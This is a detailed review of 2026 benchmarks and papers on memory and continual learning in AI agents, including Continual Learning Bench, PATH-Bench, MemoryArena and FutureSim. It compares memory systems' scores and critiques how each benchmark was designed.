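Sonnet 4.6 with plain full history had the highest average normalised gain across all six streams, at 25.4%. Ten of the 12 systems appear below. ACE is a memory system that keeps a playbook of advice and edits it after each task. Normalised reward measures a system's stateful score against a fixed baseline, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost per full run |
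|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Written notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
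| Written notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Of the dedicated memory systems, ACE did clearly worse than full history. With the same model, it cost more than three times as much and gained less than half as much. Written notes also did fairly clearly worse. Mem0, however, matched full history's gain at the same cost, though the margins of error on both gains are wide (5.9 and 9.1 points). Guan and colleagues found a similar tie in their streams. Averaged over two models and three domains, agents scored 0.469 without memory, 0.585 with full history, and 0.582 when they also maintained a library of written skills.

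A system can have a large gain and a low reward. On the cohort studies, Sonnet 4.6 with written notes had the largest gain of the 12 systems but also the lowest score. Its stateless run was so bad that even a poor stateful score was a big improvement.

The averages also don't show how results differed between streams. All 12 systems gained on database exploration, spectrum monitoring and sales prediction, but 16 of the 36 results on the other three streams were negative. The worst was in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 with written notes won about 200 fewer big blinds (the standard bet) over 120 hands than without memory. On cohort studies, seven of the 12 systems did worse with memory. Agents get no score between tasks in that stream, so it arguably doesn't meet the benchmark's own condition about feedback. Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance, because each system had only one stateless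 run and the published margins don't include the noise in that baseline.

One of the sales forecasts shows how experience can mislead an agent. After one round of feedback, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and it flattened its forecast to about 228 a year for five years. When its next score was slightly lower, it decided that it had underestimated demand for the same product and predicted growth of about 16% a year. The agent gave more weight to the latest score than to the years of sales data it had.

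### Newer models and mixed streams

*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the same six streams, but shuffled the streams together with 97 customer-service conversations at a bank. This produced a single stream of 398 tasks, in which a poker hand might follow a database question and no labels show which tasks belong together. The scores below are normalised rewards with a maximum of 1, averaged over five runs.

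| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate histories, choice of memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

Full history performed best when each stream ran alone, but here it was barely better than no memory, and for Opus 5 it was slightly worse. Performance recovered when a language model sorted the tasks into groups and each group kept its own history. Full history seems to have done well in the original benchmark partly because the designers had already separated relevant experience from irrelevant experience, which a real assistant would have to do itself.

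The last column adds a choice among five memory systems for each group. This also helped and, together with the sorting, cut costs by 65% to 72% compared with one shared history. The last column's results are weaker evidence because Philip and colleagues picked the five systems while developing their method on the same benchmark, and three of the five are statistical models that suit its numerical streams.

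A code-repair experiment in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Over 27 pairs of streams in random order, an agent that retrieved lessons only from the same family of tasks scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with the shared memory therefore did no better than the one that never updated its memory.

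### Histories that help and histories that interfere

In these experiments, the interference was a by-product of mixing tasks. In PATH-Bench, Yang and colleagues cause it deliberately by choosing which tasks fill the agent's memory between attempts at the probe task.

The tasks for these sequences were chosen from 120 coding tasks and 120 tool-use tasks in existing benchmarks, excluding those that strong models already solve reliably. For each of the 14,280 ordered pairs within each set, three models were tested to see whether being shown the solution to one task raised or lowered their score on the other. A vote across the three models then determined whether the first task was labelled as helping, harming or having no effect on the second.

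At least two of the three models agreed on 86% of the coding pairs, but they would have done so 78% of the time by choosing at random among the three options. A direct check by Yang and colleagues is more convincing. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash between three and 12 supposedly helpful examples, and its coding scores rose by 9 to 14 points. The same number of supposedly harmful examples lowered its scores by 10 to 16 points. They ran this check only on the coding tasks.

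The main experiment compared eight memory systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After a warm-up of five helpful tasks, each stream drew 70% of its tasks from either the helpful group or the harmful group. With mostly harmful tasks, the probe score fell for all eight systems, by between 0.8 points for AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, and 14.3 points for a system that retrieves old transcripts without filtering them. With mostly helpful tasks, five of the eight still scored lower at the end than after the warm-up.

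An overall average would hide this decline. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that a short test that measures an ability before learning, straight after it and again after a controlled change gives stronger evidence than a long stream with one score at the end.

Recent experience had the most influence. In a shorter test, Yang and colleagues probed the systems three times, with five tasks between each probe and the next. When the harmful tasks came before the helpful ones, seven of the eight systems improved at the last probe. In the reverse order, five of the eight lost some of their gains.

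No memory system was best at everything. CLIN, which stores rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score on the tool-use tasks but did worse than no memory on coding. AutoSkill showed the reverse pattern. The difference between the two kinds of history was also smaller on tool use, and for three of the systems a mostly harmful history did no visible extra damage. The labels may predict less well for tasks that take several turns.

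Yang and colleagues then added a filter. Before each task, a language model keeps, summarises or discards what the memory system has retrieved. This reduced forgetting in all three memory systems they tested, by up to 16.8 points. But it also lowered AutoSkill's average coding score, by 2.2 points with mostly helpful histories and 3.3 with mostly harmful ones, apparently because the filter removed some good memories along with the bad.

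### The same tasks in a different order

Yang and colleagues tested whether task order affects which system scores best, using 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench. They ran four memory systems through the same tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. CLIN had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other, where AWM, which extracts reusable workflows, moved from second place to first.

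The other three systems kept their order, so the ranking changed only because CLIN fell. Yang and colleagues report ranks and not scores, so the gap between first and fourth could be small. Two task orders are also too few to tell how often this happens. Even so, a leaderboard based on one fixed task order could have put either CLIN or AWM first.

Asawa and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the tasks within each stage of a stream and averaging over five runs. This makes a ranking depend less on luck, but the average doesn't show which histories helped and which did damage. Controlled histories do show this, although the testers have to know beforehand how the tasks affect one another.

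### Harm that an ordinary stream hides

Controlling what later tasks can reuse from earlier ones can also reveal harm caused by an agent's memory. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of task stream for coding, deep research and language reasoning. In one, later tasks deliberately reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks. In the other, which they call naive, nothing is guaranteed to be reusable. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), the harm from memory showed up only in the streams with controlled reuse.

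A likely reason is that a bad memory hurts an agent only when the agent uses it. Suppose an agent stores a garbled version of the solution to task 3. If no later task resembles task 3, the mistake doesn't lower its score, and an agent that stored the solution correctly gains nothing either. Both would score about the same as an agent with no memory. The tasks in Wu and colleagues' streams don't build on one another, so the small differences they found don't rule out larger effects, good or bad, in work where tasks do.

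### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Memory can worsen a model's performance even when it is based on correct experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve every time without memory. The model then went through the puzzles one by one with the correct solutions, rewriting its written lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that this is roughly the share it solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, its score stayed at 100%, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

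The size of that fall is a little misleading, because a perfect starting score can only go down. Ten repeat runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles give a better idea of the effect, with GPT-5.4 averaging 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. An agent with AWM succeeded 64% of the time when its memory came from eight past episodes. With 128 episodes, its success rate fell to 20%, the same as with no memory.

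Stronger models had the same problem. In another test, coding agents had full control of their memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell back to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that level. Of the other three models, two finished below it and one finished level with it. Comparing final scores with peak scores also exaggerates the decline, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

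They trace the damage to three mistakes. The model groups episodes that only look alike. It drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, so it uses a rule for one kind of puzzle on others. And if it sees many similar tasks in a row, its lessons fit those tasks too closely. Keeping the raw records avoided much of this. Agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and rewriting mostly kept their records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite after every round. Agents that were not allowed to rewrite did as well as those that could choose.

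*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models, over 346 rounds spread across 30 simulated workdays. Every combination with memory beat the same software without it, on every model. The only harm came from adding a second memory system to the notes and skills that the software already kept, which lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

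## MemoryArena: web search and shopping over several sessions

In most of the streams described so far, earlier tasks can make a later one easier, but the agent can attempt the later task without them. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark designed so that later steps depend on earlier ones. It splits a long job into a chain of sessions. Each job begins with an empty memory, and at the start of each later session the software adds material from the agent's memory system to the prompt.

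The benchmark has 701 of these jobs, which the paper calls tasks. They contain 4,850 sessions in total and take 57 actions on average.

| Domain | Tasks | Sessions per task | Average length of a task's record (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | 122,400 |
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 41,500 |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | 40,600 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 18,100 |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 14,100 |

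The mathematics and physics tasks come from research papers. Experts broke each paper's central claim into intermediate results, which the agent has to derive in order. Depending on the memory system, agents got the final result right in 11% to 25% of the mathematics tasks and 25% to 60% of the physics tasks. There are only 20 physics tasks, so each one changes the physics score by five percentage points.

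### How one search question becomes a chain

The search tasks start from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions that agents answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. A typical question describes a person, a band or a paper through a list of obscure facts.

He and colleagues first gave the questions to a language-model agent with search tools and removed the ones it solved in one go. A language model then split each remaining question into sub-questions that add one condition at a time. Human annotators checked the splits for repetition and mistakes, and answered each sub-question using only what the earlier ones had established. They discarded any chain in which a sub-question relied on something later in the chain. This left 221 chains, each ending with the original question in full.

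In one of the paper's examples, the final question asks for a person who got to name a location, took their first degree and later degrees at different universities, and was second author of a paper whose other authors the question describes. The first sub-question asks only for someone whose first degree came from a different university than their postgraduate degrees, and the agent answered Barack Obama. The next asks whether this person got to name a location, and the agent reported that a street and a species of fish were named after Obama. It ran 19 searches to find out whether Obama had attended a certain society's convention, and gave Obama as its final answer with 95% confidence.

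The agent's memory worked well and carried its first answer through every later session, but the agent would have done better to forget that answer, because it was a guess. A huge number of people fit the first sub-question, and the agent had no way to tell which one would meet the later conditions.

The splitting instructions may be part of the cause. They required the language model to make every sub-question "completely self-contained and answerable independently", which is nearly the opposite of what a dependent chain needs. In the published examples, some sub-questions refer to an earlier answer, while others can stand alone.

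The last step restates every condition, so an agent with an empty memory could answer it. Only the initial filter makes memory necessary, and that filter is based on what one agent could do. A stronger agent might solve many of the 221 questions in a single session, so the search tasks will probably test memory less well as models improve.

### One shopping bundle from start to finish

Each shopping task takes place in WebShop and consists of six purchases that have to go together. In one task, the agent has $220 for a set of skincare products and begins by buying the highest-rated cleanser on a list.

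In the next session, the agent needs to buy a toner. According to the instructions, a gel cleanser pairs well with an astringent but should not be paired with milky or rose toners, and cream and foam cleansers have different rules. To apply the right rule, the agent has to remember that it bought a gel. A witch hazel astringent on the list would qualify. If several toners qualify, the agent should choose the one with the highest rating.

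The agent then buys an active treatment, a weekly treatment and a moisturiser, each of which has to suit the earlier purchases and meet a preference about price or rating. Its last purchase should be the most expensive compatible applicator. The options include a soft facial brush.

In the shopping tasks, compatibility between products depends on exact words. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) tests a memory system on MemoryArena, using a shopping prompt that instructs the agent to consider only keywords that literally appear in the product text. If the agent bought a gel cleanser, a stored note such as "bought a cleanser" would be useless for checking compatibility because it omits the word "gel".

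He et al. show this kind of loss in a home-cinema task. The agent had bought a compact soundbar and now needed a television wall mount. Under the task's rules, compact products go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. An agent with its full history chose an articulating mount. An agent that searched old records by keyword did not retrieve the soundbar purchase and bought a low-profile mount.

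Other failures have little to do with memory. In another skincare task, GPT-5-mini was supposed to find the cheapest suitable gel cream. It bought the first one it looked at, for $19.99, although a suitable one further down the list cost $13.45.

The lists also make it possible to estimate how well an agent could do with no memory at all. Each has five options: the right product, two others that are compatible, and two that are not. Suppose an agent ignores compatibility and always picks the best of the five by price or rating. If price and rating are unrelated to compatibility, its pick will be compatible three times out of five, and will then also be the right product. The first purchase has no earlier purchase to match, so the agent should always get it right. Its expected share of correct purchases is

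(1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.67

and it would complete a whole bundle 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. He and colleagues did not run agents with their memory wiped, so nobody has checked this estimate against real behaviour. But it is higher than the shopping scores of every retrieval and dedicated memory system they tested.

### Group travel

In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is already fixed, and five to eight others join the trip one at a time. Each new traveller follows the same plan except where they ask for something different. Some want to share an activity with an earlier traveller, such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day. Others want something defined by comparison, such as a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. The agent therefore has to remember what it booked for the earlier travellers, and requests can form chains of dependencies up to four links long.

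### Why success can exceed progress

MemoryArena has two main scores. Progress is the share of a task's sessions that the agent gets right, averaged over all tasks:

progress = average of (sessions passed / sessions in the task)

Success is the share of tasks the agent completes. In shopping and travel, the final bundle or plan must satisfy every requirement. In search, mathematics and physics, only the last step counts.

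In a task with eight sub-questions, where the last is the original question, an agent that answers only the last one correctly gets a success of 1 and a progress of 1/8. An agent that answers all but the last correctly gets a success of 0 and a progress of 7/8.

The first pattern seems to be common in search. There, 10 of the 13 systems that He and colleagues tested had a higher success rate than progress score, although they write that most methods make much more progress than their success rates suggest. The vague early sub-questions probably explain this. The public dataset for *MemoryArena* lists one reference answer for each sub-question, so an agent that names a different person who also fits may get no credit. By the last step, the agent has all the conditions and a better chance of finding the right person.

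### Results by type of memory

The retrieval and dedicated memory systems all ran on one model, which the paper calls both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1-mini. It is called GPT-5-mini below. The full-history agents ran on four models. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks stored records by the words they share with the current question. The last column gives the average share of a traveller's constraints that the agent met.

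| Memory | Search success | Search progress | Shopping success | Shopping progress | Travel constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GPT-5-mini | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Full history, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
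| Retrieval by keyword (BM25) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| MemoRAG (retrieval with a global summary) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GraphRAG (retrieval from a graph) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mem0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Letta | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
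| Mirix | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

On the web search tasks, plain keyword retrieval had the highest success rate, 0.28, while the full-history agents scored between 0.02 and 0.07. When both methods used GPT-5-mini, keyword retrieval scored 0.28 and full history scored 0.06. Keyword retrieval was slower, taking 149 seconds per sub-question instead of 60.

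He and colleagues attribute the poor full-history results to long search records, which fill the context window with irrelevant material and old mistakes. One chain describes a Ghanaian doctor who sailed to Scotland on a ship called the *Copacabana*. The full-history agent named a doctor in the first session, but by the last its context contained a lot of material about shipwrecks. When asked for the doctor's name, it gave the SS *Edmund Fitzgerald*, a freighter that sank in Lake Superior.

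Full history did better in shopping, but much of its lead in the table comes from stronger models. On GPT-5-mini, its progress was 0.58, barely above the 0.56 for keyword retrieval. A second set of runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent throughout, makes for a fairer comparison:

| Memory | Search success | Shopping success | Shopping progress | Travel constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
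| Retrieval by meaning | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| MemoRAG | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Letta | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With the stronger model, full history is clearly ahead in shopping. Its progress rose from 0.58 with GPT-5-mini to 0.79, while neither retrieval system improved. A stronger model still can't use details that the retrieval system doesn't return. In search, the retrieval systems are ahead of full history, as they were with GPT-5-mini, so the best kind of memory depends on the task even when the model stays the same.

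No system completed a travel task in either set of runs, but this understates their performance because success requires a correct plan for every traveller. Sonnet 4.6 with full history met 89% of the constraints, and each traveller has about eight. If the errors were independent, the agent would get a whole plan right 0.89⁸, or 39%, of the time, and seven plans in a row about 0.15% of the time. It actually got 20% of the plans right.

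The travel tasks also show that agents have trouble using information that is already in their context. Full-history agents satisfied 48% of constraints that didn't depend on an earlier choice, 29% of those one link away and 15% of those four links away. These figures include only cases where the earlier links were correct, so the decline isn't only due to accumulated mistakes.

### Tests with correct answers in memory

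An early mistake can ruin the rest of a chain even if the agent remembers everything. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put the correct results of earlier sessions into memory. They told the paper's reviewers that this raised success by 0.01 or less in search, shopping, travel and mathematics, whether the agent used full history, Mirix or keyword retrieval.

MemoryArena also gave full-history agents the correct earlier results, with short summaries of how to reach them. Success rose by 0.016 in shopping, 0.05 in travel and 0.16 in mathematics. For search, the published paper gives an increase of 0.05, from 0.06, but the reply to reviewers gives 0.54.

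An increase to 0.60 would mean that a short, correct record removes most of the difficulty, while an increase to 0.11 would mean that most of it remains. According to the reply, search showed the clearest improvement, which fits the larger figure, but overall success stayed low, which fits the smaller one. Until someone repeats the test, it will be unclear whether memory or reasoning is the main obstacle in search.

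### Carrying facts or learning to search

Unlike LoCoMo and other recall tests, MemoryArena requires agents to use information from their own earlier actions. In its shopping and travel tasks, a choice can depend on something the agent has already bought or booked, which the current instructions don't repeat.

He and colleagues also say that the benchmark measures whether agents acquire new skills, but the web tasks offer little opportunity for that. The agent's memory starts empty in every chain, so anything it learns about searching is lost before the next chain. A search chain has seven or eight steps on average, all about the same target. An agent could do well by carrying the right facts forward without getting better at searching.

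The results for ReasoningBank fit this reading. It stores general lessons about how to solve problems, which don't include details such as whether the agent bought a gel or a foam. It had the lowest shopping progress of all the systems, 0.27, and met none of the travel constraints.

MemoryArena also has no drift, because the documents and products are the same in every session. One reviewer called this a limitation because the benchmark can't test whether an agent distinguishes fresh memories from stale ones. He et al. replied that they had deliberately kept past information relevant, and that outside events would add difficulties beyond memory.

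Another reviewer asked for a test with the whole task in one long session, to measure how much dividing it up hurts performance. The researchers declined because very long contexts cause problems of their own. A stateless run, in which the agent keeps no memory between sessions, would avoid that objection. The paper doesn't include one, so we can't tell from its results how much any system improves on having no memory.

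### Follow-up comparisons under matched conditions

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, compared four kinds of memory using the same model (GPT-5-mini), tasks and scoring. One of the four was MemoryLake, which their employer sells. MemoryLake keeps confirmed conclusions, supporting evidence and reusable experience in separate stores.

| Memory | Search: final answers right (of 20) | Shopping: purchases right (of 900) | Shopping: bundles right (of 150) | Travel constraints met |
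|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLake | 4 | 29.6% | 0 | 43.0% |
| Mem0 | 3 | 24.3% | 0 | 27.2% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 2 | 29.7% | 0 | 45.7% |
| Full history | 2 | 30.0% | 1 | 53.1% |

In search, the systems differed by only one or two questions, which could easily be chance. Retrieval and full history tied. He and colleagues found a large gap between them, but 20 questions are too few to confirm or overturn that result. In shopping, three of the four systems scored almost the same. All four got far fewer purchases right than the 45% to 58% that the same kinds of memory achieved in the original paper. They also scored well below the 67% estimated above for a careful shopper without memory, so much of the difficulty probably lies in finding and comparing products.

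Zhan and colleagues also found that technical details can change the search scores more than the choice of memory system does. Mem0's service rejects any entry above 100,000 tokens, and the record of one sub-question could be more than twice that long. In the first run, Mem0 never reached a final question and scored 0 out of 20. After they shortened its entries, it scored 3. They didn't make this change for any other system, so Mem0's search result isn't strictly comparable with the others.

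They then ran MemoryLake alone on all 221 search tasks. It answered 37 final questions correctly (16.7%), and 59 (26.7%) after they reran the steps that had produced no answer. That increase is larger than the gap between MemoryLake and Mem0 on the 20 shared questions. The benchmark's code can also drop a question from the results when the agent gives no answer, instead of scoring it as wrong, which may make a system that often fails to answer look better than it is.

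In *GAAMA*, Paul, Sharma and Sareen (2026) isolated the recall part of the benchmark. They compared five memory systems, including their own, and allowed each to return at most 1,000 words. After every step they added the correct answer to memory, whatever the agent had said. The agent answered only from what its memory returned, without searching for anything.

The five systems scored between 69.9% and 76.6% on the search chains, with partial credit allowed and the first step excluded. Paul and colleagues say that from the second step onwards every answer is already in memory. The chain about the Ghanaian doctor may be an exception, since its second sub-question asks for the year he died. If they are right about most chains, much of the difficulty in the original search tasks lies in finding the answer, and an agent that has it can usually carry it forward. That is hard to reconcile with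 the test in which He and colleagues supplied correct earlier results and saw almost no improvement. The findings may differ because He and colleagues' agents had to pick those results out of long search records, while Paul and colleagues' agent read a short extract.

Paul and colleagues found a bigger difference between memory systems in travel planning. They report that 73% of the items in an itinerary can be copied from the plan in the prompt and another 18% require a database search. They therefore scored only the places that a traveller asked to share with an earlier traveller, which have to come from memory. Their own system, GAAMA, recovered 48.6% of these, HippoRAG 2 46.2%, A-Mem 40.9%, Mem0 17.9%, and Nemori, which stores narrative summaries, 12.8%. For Mem0 and Nemori, the name of the place reached the prompt in only 15% to 17% of cases. Mem0 had often summarised the options without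 recording which one the traveller chose.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory methods and MemoryArena's own keyword retrieval on the travel and mathematics tasks, using Qwen3-8B. With this small model, the choice of memory hardly mattered in travel planning, where all 12 methods met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints. Full history solved the most mathematics tasks, nine out of 40, but only three more than keyword retrieval.

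One follow-up, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), tests a memory system called DeMem with GPT-4.1-mini, but takes its retrieval baseline from the original MemoryArena paper, which ran the retrieval systems on GPT-5-mini. Any difference between DeMem and that baseline could therefore come from the model rather than the memory system.

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses the official code with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, for all the memory methods it compares. It also counts how many searches an agent makes before answering the final question. Two systems with the same success rate could differ a lot on this count if one reuses what it found earlier and the other has to search for it again.

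## Search and browsing while the web changes

Unlike MemoryArena's fixed collection, the real web keeps changing. Prices change, new reports supersede old ones, and a redesign can move the search box. Some of an agent's stored memories of the web will therefore become false, and a realistic test has to include such memories.

The live web changes a lot, but nobody can repeat a test on it. If an agent scores higher in June than in March, it may have learned something, or someone may have published a page that answers the questions. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) adds that correct answers go out of date, websites block automated visitors, and major redesigns take a long time to arrive. A frozen copy of the web avoids these problems but removes the change. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, doesn't solve this, because an agent gets an error whenever it needs a page that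 the archive never saved.

Three projects instead let testers control the change, and each covers a different kind of change. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays dated news articles one day at a time, so new facts keep arriving. Ishmam and Marino built three websites, each in six designs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses web applications in which the agent's earlier actions create the situation it faces next.

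| Kind of change | Test | Longest stretch over which the agent carries anything forward |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | FutureSim | 330 questions over about three months |
| New page layouts | TimeWarp | None, since every task starts afresh |
| Changes made by the agent | Web-application chains | 10 steps in one conversation |

New facts are the only kind of change that has been tested over a long stream. The migration in Continual Learning Bench's database stream resembles a new layout, but it changes tables, not web pages. Froger and colleagues ran long assistant sessions in which the agent's own changes built up over many tasks, but they did not separate the effects of those changes from the effects of a growing conversation.

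### Replaying three months of news

A FutureSim run starts on 24 December 2025. The agent receives a file of 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister, and can search 7.12 million news articles published up to that date. It chooses which questions to forecast and assigns probabilities to up to five possible answers for each. When the agent ends the day, the software adds the next day's articles to the collection. It also reveals the answer to any question that events have settled, along with the agent's score. The agent can then revise its open forecasts. By the end of March, the software has added another 244,000 articles.

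Goel and colleagues used a language model to write questions from Al Jazeera articles, and kept only 330 questions from a starting pool of more than 10,000 articles. One discarded question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States over measles in April 2026. GPT-5.5 worked out the answer, Mexico, from reports published in November 2025, even though the question appeared to be about the future.

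For each question, the score is

skill score = 1 − sum of (p − y)²

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent left it out. p is the probability the agent assigned to an answer, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks, who won the 2026 Super Bowl, a 55% chance, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. It scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. If it gives the Seahawks 20% and the Chiefs 70%, it scores 1 − 0.64 − 0.49 = −0.13. This confident mistake scores lower than making no forecast, which scores zero.

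GPT-5.5 did best, and its top choice was correct on about a quarter of the questions. One of its runs took 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the software condensed the conversation several times. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus all ended with scores below zero when run with their standard software. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation, until the researchers added instructions to keep updating their forecasts.

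Forecasts also tended to become more accurate as the weeks passed, but this is weak evidence of learning. Anyone can forecast an election better the day before than two months before. Goel and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.5 under other conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 24.8% |
| Simulation with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question asked separately, one day before its answer became known | 31.2% |
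| Same, but with a single search for the question's title | About half of 31.2% |

New articles added about seven points, and the ability to run several searches in a row added even more. In the third row, an agent that came to each question fresh scored 6.4 points higher than one that had followed the news for three months, the opposite of what we would expect if memory helped. Old forecasts may have held the second agent back. But the fresh agent also had an easier job, because it could concentrate on one question and never had to choose which of several hundred to revisit. Giving both agents the same computation per question would help to separate the two explanations.

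### What the forecasters remember

Goel and colleagues also built their own software for the task. It clears the conversation each day and makes the agent update its notes before moving on. Some notes belong to a single question and others are general. Agents used them to keep lessons from settled questions, evidence from earlier searches, and their reasons for a forecast. With this software, the three models that had finished below zero finished above it. The software also added advice on forecasting and warnings about remaining context, so the notes may not explain the whole improvement.

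In a more direct test, all three models did worse without notes. This is close to a comparison of stateful and stateless runs, but an agent without notes could still learn from the question file, which lists its latest forecasts and the answers to settled questions. The test therefore measures what notes add to that file.

Notes helped most visibly when a search returned weak or outdated articles. Agents with notes tended to keep a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without them reasoned from scratch and overreacted to what they had just read. Keeping an earlier estimate does harm when that estimate is bad. Some agents treated guesses in their notes as established facts and became overconfident.

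Goel and colleagues tested this persistence by starting five models from the same poor forecasts, made by Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less and Qwen barely improved. None reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the software repeatedly showed them that their forecasts were losing points.

FutureSim mostly adds facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests a slightly different ability, replacing an old fact without disturbing the others. It uses four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions, did best on facts that had changed. But its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26, which looks like a side effect of updating.

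That loss is doubtful. The test used only 50 unchanged facts, so the fall amounts to about three answers. Many of the supposed changes were also only reformatted text or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones largely disappeared. Automatically collected edits are an easy source of drift, but someone has to check that they reflect changes in the facts themselves.

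### Weighting experiences by whether they helped

FutureSim's agents decide for themselves which notes to trust. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, the outcomes of earlier forecasts decide. Each stored experience has a weight that starts at 1. When a new question arrives, the system multiplies each experience's weight by its similarity to the question and retrieves up to five of the highest-ranked. A language model turns them into a short guideline. The agent then forecasts twice, once with the guideline and once without it. When the answer is known, the system updates each experience that it used:

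new weight = old weight + (Brier score without memory − Brier score with memory)

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. If the agent scores 0.40 without the guideline and 0.25 with it, every experience behind the guideline gains 0.15. Experiences behind a guideline that worsens the score lose weight in the same way. An experience that was once useful can therefore lose weight after the world changes, even if nobody notices it is outdated.

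In effect, the system runs a small stateless comparison on every question, which requires a second forecast each time. The resulting signal is noisy. A guideline that favours underdogs gets credit whenever an underdog happens to win, and all the retrieved experiences receive equal credit, including any that contributed nothing.

The system draws new experiences from the worst 30% of its forecasts, writing a lesson from each and keeping it only if it improves a second forecast of the same question. This check is imperfect because the outcome is already known when the lesson is written, so a lesson can pass by including a hint about the answer.

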